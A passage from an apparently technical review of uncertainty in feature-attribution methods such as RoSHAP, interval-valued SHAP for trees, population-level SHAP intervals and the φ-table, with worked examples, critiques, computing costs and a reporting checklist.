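where P₀ⱼ is the share of models in which the feature's total is zero, mⱼ is the median of the nonzero totals, and sⱼ is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature scores highly if the models use it often, if its effect is large and if the effect varies little.

In a simulation with 600 rows and 1,000 features, only ten features carried information about the outcome. With 1,000 repetitions, RoSHAP placed eight of the ten in its top 12. An ordinary SHAP ranking from one model placed five in its top 12 (four according to the text, but five in the table) and gave the strongest feature a score of zero. This is good evidence for refitting the model but weaker evidence for RoSHAP's formula, because the comparison was with rankings from single models and not with a plain average over the same 1,000 models.

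The formula can mislead when two features are interchangeable. In the earlier example with two nearly identical income columns, suppose half of the refitted models use only one column and half use only the other. Each column has a total of 2 in half of the models and 0 in the rest, which gives it a RoSHAP score of 0.5 × 2²/1 = 2. A minor feature with a total of about 0.5 in every model and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 0.5²/0.05 = 5, so it outranks both income columns even though income contributes about four times as much in every model. Grouping the two columns before calculating the score would avoid this.

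Xiang and colleagues prove that a feature's total is approximately normally distributed if the rows' scores are independent and no small group of rows dominates the total. They use this to justify fewer repetitions. But all the rows in one repetition get their scores from the same model, so independence is doubtful. For example, if a model never uses a feature, that feature's score is zero for every row, which happened to one of the ten informative features in 37% of the repetitions. For leukaemia data with 72 samples and 7,129 gene measurements, Xiang and colleagues found that a few samples could dominate the variance, so they estimated the distribution directly from 500 repetitions.

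In the simulation, ten repetitions were enough to rank eight informative features in the top 12, but the scores were imprecise. One feature scored 780 with ten repetitions and 339 with 1,000. RoSHAP divides by a standard deviation, which is typically off by about a quarter when estimated from ten values.

RoSHAP also differs from an interval for Alice's scores because it usually ranks features over a whole dataset and combines size and spread in one number, so a reader can't recover either. But Xiang and colleagues also apply the framework to single images. In one example, the highest score was on the water in one repetition and on the ship in another, and a map of the standard deviations shows where the highlight is unreliable. They leave variation in the model, rather than in the data sample, to future work.

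CXPlain also uses the bootstrap but leaves the original model unchanged. According to *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, it trains a second model to produce the attributions and uses the bootstrap to estimate their variance. Its intervals therefore cover variation in the second model but not in the original model.

### Interval-valued SHAP for trees

In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ask how much a few extra data rows could change an attribution if the tree's structure stayed the same. A leaf at the end of a decision tree predicts the share of its training rows that belong to a class. If 20 of its 60 borrowers defaulted, it predicts 0.33. Two more borrowers with unknown outcomes could change this to as little as 20/62 (0.32) or as much as 22/62 (0.35).

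When the tree is fixed, each SHAP score is a weighted sum of the leaves' predictions. The user chooses the number of extra rows, and the program adds them one at a time, each to the leaf where it lowers the score most. It then repeats the process to raise the score as far as possible. The two results are the ends of a worst-case interval. Another version averages the ends over random placements, which gives narrower intervals.

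The worst-case intervals for two patients in a diabetes dataset, with two extra rows, were:

| Feature | First patient, predicted healthy | Second patient, predicted diabetic |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.133 to 0.141 | 0.334 to 0.365 |
| Body mass index | 0.122 to 0.135 | 0.084 to 0.095 |
| Family history score | 0.019 to 0.022 | 0.099 to 0.114 |
| Age | 0.053 to 0.073 | 0.027 to 0.034 |

These scores are absolute values, so they don't show that body mass index counted against the diabetic prediction for the second patient. Glucose clearly ranks highest for that patient. For the first patient, the intervals for glucose and body mass index overlap, but both are well above the rest. The order of the two may be fixed despite the overlap, because they may reach the ends of their intervals under different placements of the rows. Zhu and colleagues note that an interval for the difference between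 the two scores would show whether the order can change, but they leave the details to future work.

These intervals have no coverage probability, since their width depends on how many extra rows the user chooses. With two extra rows, they are much narrower than sampling error would suggest. For a share of 20 in 60, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.12 on either side, while two extra rows can move the share down by 0.01 or up by 0.02. Zhu and colleagues suggest increasing the number of rows until the top-k sets start to change, which would show how much new data it takes to change the ranking.

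Assuming a fixed tree excludes much of the variation that retraining causes. If the tree uses only tax income, form income gets a score of zero with an interval from 0 to 0, however many rows the user adds. A retrained tree might use form income instead. The interval is useful if a hospital has approved a particular tree and updates only the predictions in its leaves, but it doesn't indicate what a new tree would do. For random forests, the calculation can also place rows in combinations of leaves that no patient could reach, so the intervals may be wider than necessary.

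### Intervals for a population

Some users want to know which features matter in the population, regardless of which model is used. An interval for one model's scores cannot show this because, as *But Are You Sure?* explains, several models can perform equally well and give different explanations of the data.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) defines its target as a feature's mean absolute SHAP score across the population, computed for the regression function, which gives the average outcome among all people with given feature values. This target does not depend on any fitted model.

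The obvious way to estimate a feature's importance is to average the absolute values of a trained model's SHAP scores, but errors in the model do not cancel out in this average. If a feature has no effect and its estimated scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, their mean absolute value is about 0.04, however many people the analyst includes. An interval around 0.04 could be very narrow and still exclude the true value of zero.

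The method of Whitehouse and colleagues has three main steps:

1. It estimates the regression function and the SHAP scores from the data.
2. It adds correction terms, partly based on the gaps between actual and predicted outcomes, so that small errors in these estimates largely cancel.
3. It averages the corrected values over pairs of observations, because SHAP compares each person with others from the population.

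The corrections also require a smooth function, but the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, so the method replaces it with a smooth curve that gets closer to the absolute value as the dataset grows. Whitehouse and colleagues prove that the final estimate is approximately normal in large samples, which gives a valid confidence interval.

The proof assumes that the outcome is bounded and that any mixture of two people's features could occur in the population. The second assumption fails when two income columns are identical, because nobody has a high income in one and a low income in the other. The data contain no information about the average outcome for such a person, so no statistical correction can recover it. The intervals are therefore unavailable for exact duplicates, where different models can disagree most about how to divide the credit. When features are strongly but not perfectly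 correlated, the method may still work but will depend heavily on a few unusual people.

### The standard errors in a φ-table

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP scores and fits a linear regression to the model's predictions using only those features. It then lists each feature's SHAP importance next to its regression coefficient, standard error, confidence interval and p-value. These regression statistics describe how the features relate to the model's predictions, although the table can look like a population result.

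The standard errors measure uncertainty in the regression coefficients, not in the SHAP scores or their ranks. Kim and colleagues say that these errors are not adjusted for the selection of features. They also do not include variation from retraining, because the regression describes the predictions of one fixed model.

An important feature can have a regression coefficient of zero. Suppose a model returns (x₁² − 1) + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. The mean absolute SHAP score is 0.97 for x₁ and 0.80 for x₂, so x₁ is more important. But its regression coefficient is zero, because the output rises equally on both sides of x₁ = 0. A reader who used the coefficient's p-value to test importance would discard the more important feature.

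Kim and colleagues include two checks in the table. The first is the share of variation in the model's predictions that the regression reproduces. In this example, that share would be only a third if the table listed both features. The second check measures how much the coefficients change when the program resamples the rows used for the explanation. If the share is low, the coefficients describe little of what the model does, even if they are precise.

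### Precise answers to the wrong question

The main objection to all these intervals is that they can be narrow around the wrong quantity. Exact Shapley values would have intervals of zero width, yet changing the baseline reversed their ranking in the earlier example of x₁ + x₂. The applicant in the example above also can't conclude from the interval of 0.27 to 0.35 for savings that saving more would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even an exact SHAP score doesn't guarantee the direction of a feature's effect.

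The objection is correct, and the coverage tests do not address it, because they compare each interval with its own method's target. But it is a reason to state the target along with the interval. If the intervals are too wide to separate the features, the ranking is unreliable as an estimate of any target. If they are narrow, the analyst still has to check that the target fits her question, for instance by changing the applicant's savings and rerunning the model.

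An analyst could also calculate the scores with several reasonable baselines, but should report the results separately. Baselines are chosen rather than drawn at random, so a single interval spanning all the results would have no coverage probability.

### Computing time

Estimating the sampling error usually takes little extra computation. BayesLIME, the KernelSHAP intervals and the rank tests get their standard errors from model runs that the attribution needs anyway. Reducing the error takes more computation, since halving the width of an interval requires four times as many draws. StableSHAP limits the extra draws to features whose order is unclear, and a user who accepts ties can avoid most of them.

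Retraining takes more computation. Xiang and colleagues note that using ten repetitions instead of 1,000 reduces the SHAP computation by a factor of 100, but the resulting estimate of the spread is rough. Averaging over retrained models, as Caraker and colleagues propose, takes a similar amount of computation. A bank would have to train the extra models only once for each new version of its system, but it would have to compute each applicant's explanation under all of them. One of the SHAP configurations of Hwang and colleagues took 9.6 seconds per borrower. At that speed, 25 models would take four minutes per borrower, or 25 days for 9,000 borrowers on one processor. Four minutes per borrower is practical for disputed decisions, or for a random sample of applicants that shows how much the reasons typically vary. A bank that only wants to explain the model it used doesn't need the extra models.

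### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that a study should report with an attribution. They illustrate the list with a short example, a credit model explained by TreeSHAP:

| Item | What to report | Credit example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and the output explained | boosted trees, probability of default |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed | 14 columns |
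| R3 | Baseline | 1,000 rows representing the training data |
| R4 | Value function or type of perturbation | marginal |
| R5 | Path or choice of coalitions | exact calculation for trees |
| R6 | Mathematical properties | completeness and others |
| R7 | Number of samples, seeds, variance | exact, no sampling error |
| R8 | Whether the attribution changes when the model's weights are random | yes |
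| R9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | infidelity of 0.012 |
| R10 | Known problems | income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The checklist would prevent many misunderstandings when people compare methods, because R1 to R5 largely define the target quantity. But the example shows that a completed checklist can easily contain an unnoticed error. If the 1,000 rows in R3 are a random sample of the training data, the scores have background error, and "no sampling error" in R7 is wrong. If the standard deviation between single-row scores were 0.2, the standard error would be about 0.006. The example also lacks the measure of stability that R9 requires.

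R7 covers the approximation and randomness of the attribution method but not results from retrained models. Sarpong and Commey treat uncertainty from training as an open problem. Results from retrained models are unnecessary for a claim about one deployed model, but a study that draws conclusions about genes or borrowers should include them. R9 should also cover why the chosen faithfulness measure fits the question, because the attribution that scores best can depend on the measure. Sarpong and Commey describe the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

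Repeated runs are the simplest way to complete R7, and they don't have to take more computing time. Five SHAP runs with 100 new background rows each need as many model evaluations as one run with 500 rows, and their average is about as accurate. They also show how much the scores vary between runs, which a single run can't show. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the five scores divided by √5. With so few runs, this estimate is typically off by about a third, so 20 smaller runs would be better if each still has enough coalitions.

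Reporting how often each feature reached the top three also helps. In Alice's five runs, existing credit lines scored about 0.004 at least three times and 0.084 once. An average with a standard error would describe this badly, while "in the top three in one run of five" is easy to understand. The bank should fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them, so it can't pick the list it prefers. If its background rows are a sample of the training data, it must also draw new rows for every run, or the spread won't include the error from sampling the background.

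The following table shows which source of variation each method covers and how far its tests support it.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesLIME, BayesSHAP | altered copies or coalitions | model, baseline, kernel | coverage of 95% intervals fell to 87.9% in BayesSHAP's worst case |
| BayLIME | altered copies | model, prior | more consistent with a prior; small gains in finding known triggers |
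| Rank tests | random draws in SHAP or LIME | model, definition of the target | errors of at most 4% at the 5% level |
| CXPlain | training of the explanation model | model that makes the prediction | no coverage result considered here |
| RoSHAP | training rows | training settings | found 8 of 10 informative features in its top 12, against 5 for one SHAP run |
| Interval-valued SHAP | predictions in the leaves | structure of the tree | bounds for a chosen number of extra rows, with no coverage probability |
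| Population intervals | sample of people | definition of SHAP, set of features | proof of correct coverage in large samples |
| φ-table | rows used in the regression | model, selected features | standard errors for coefficients only |
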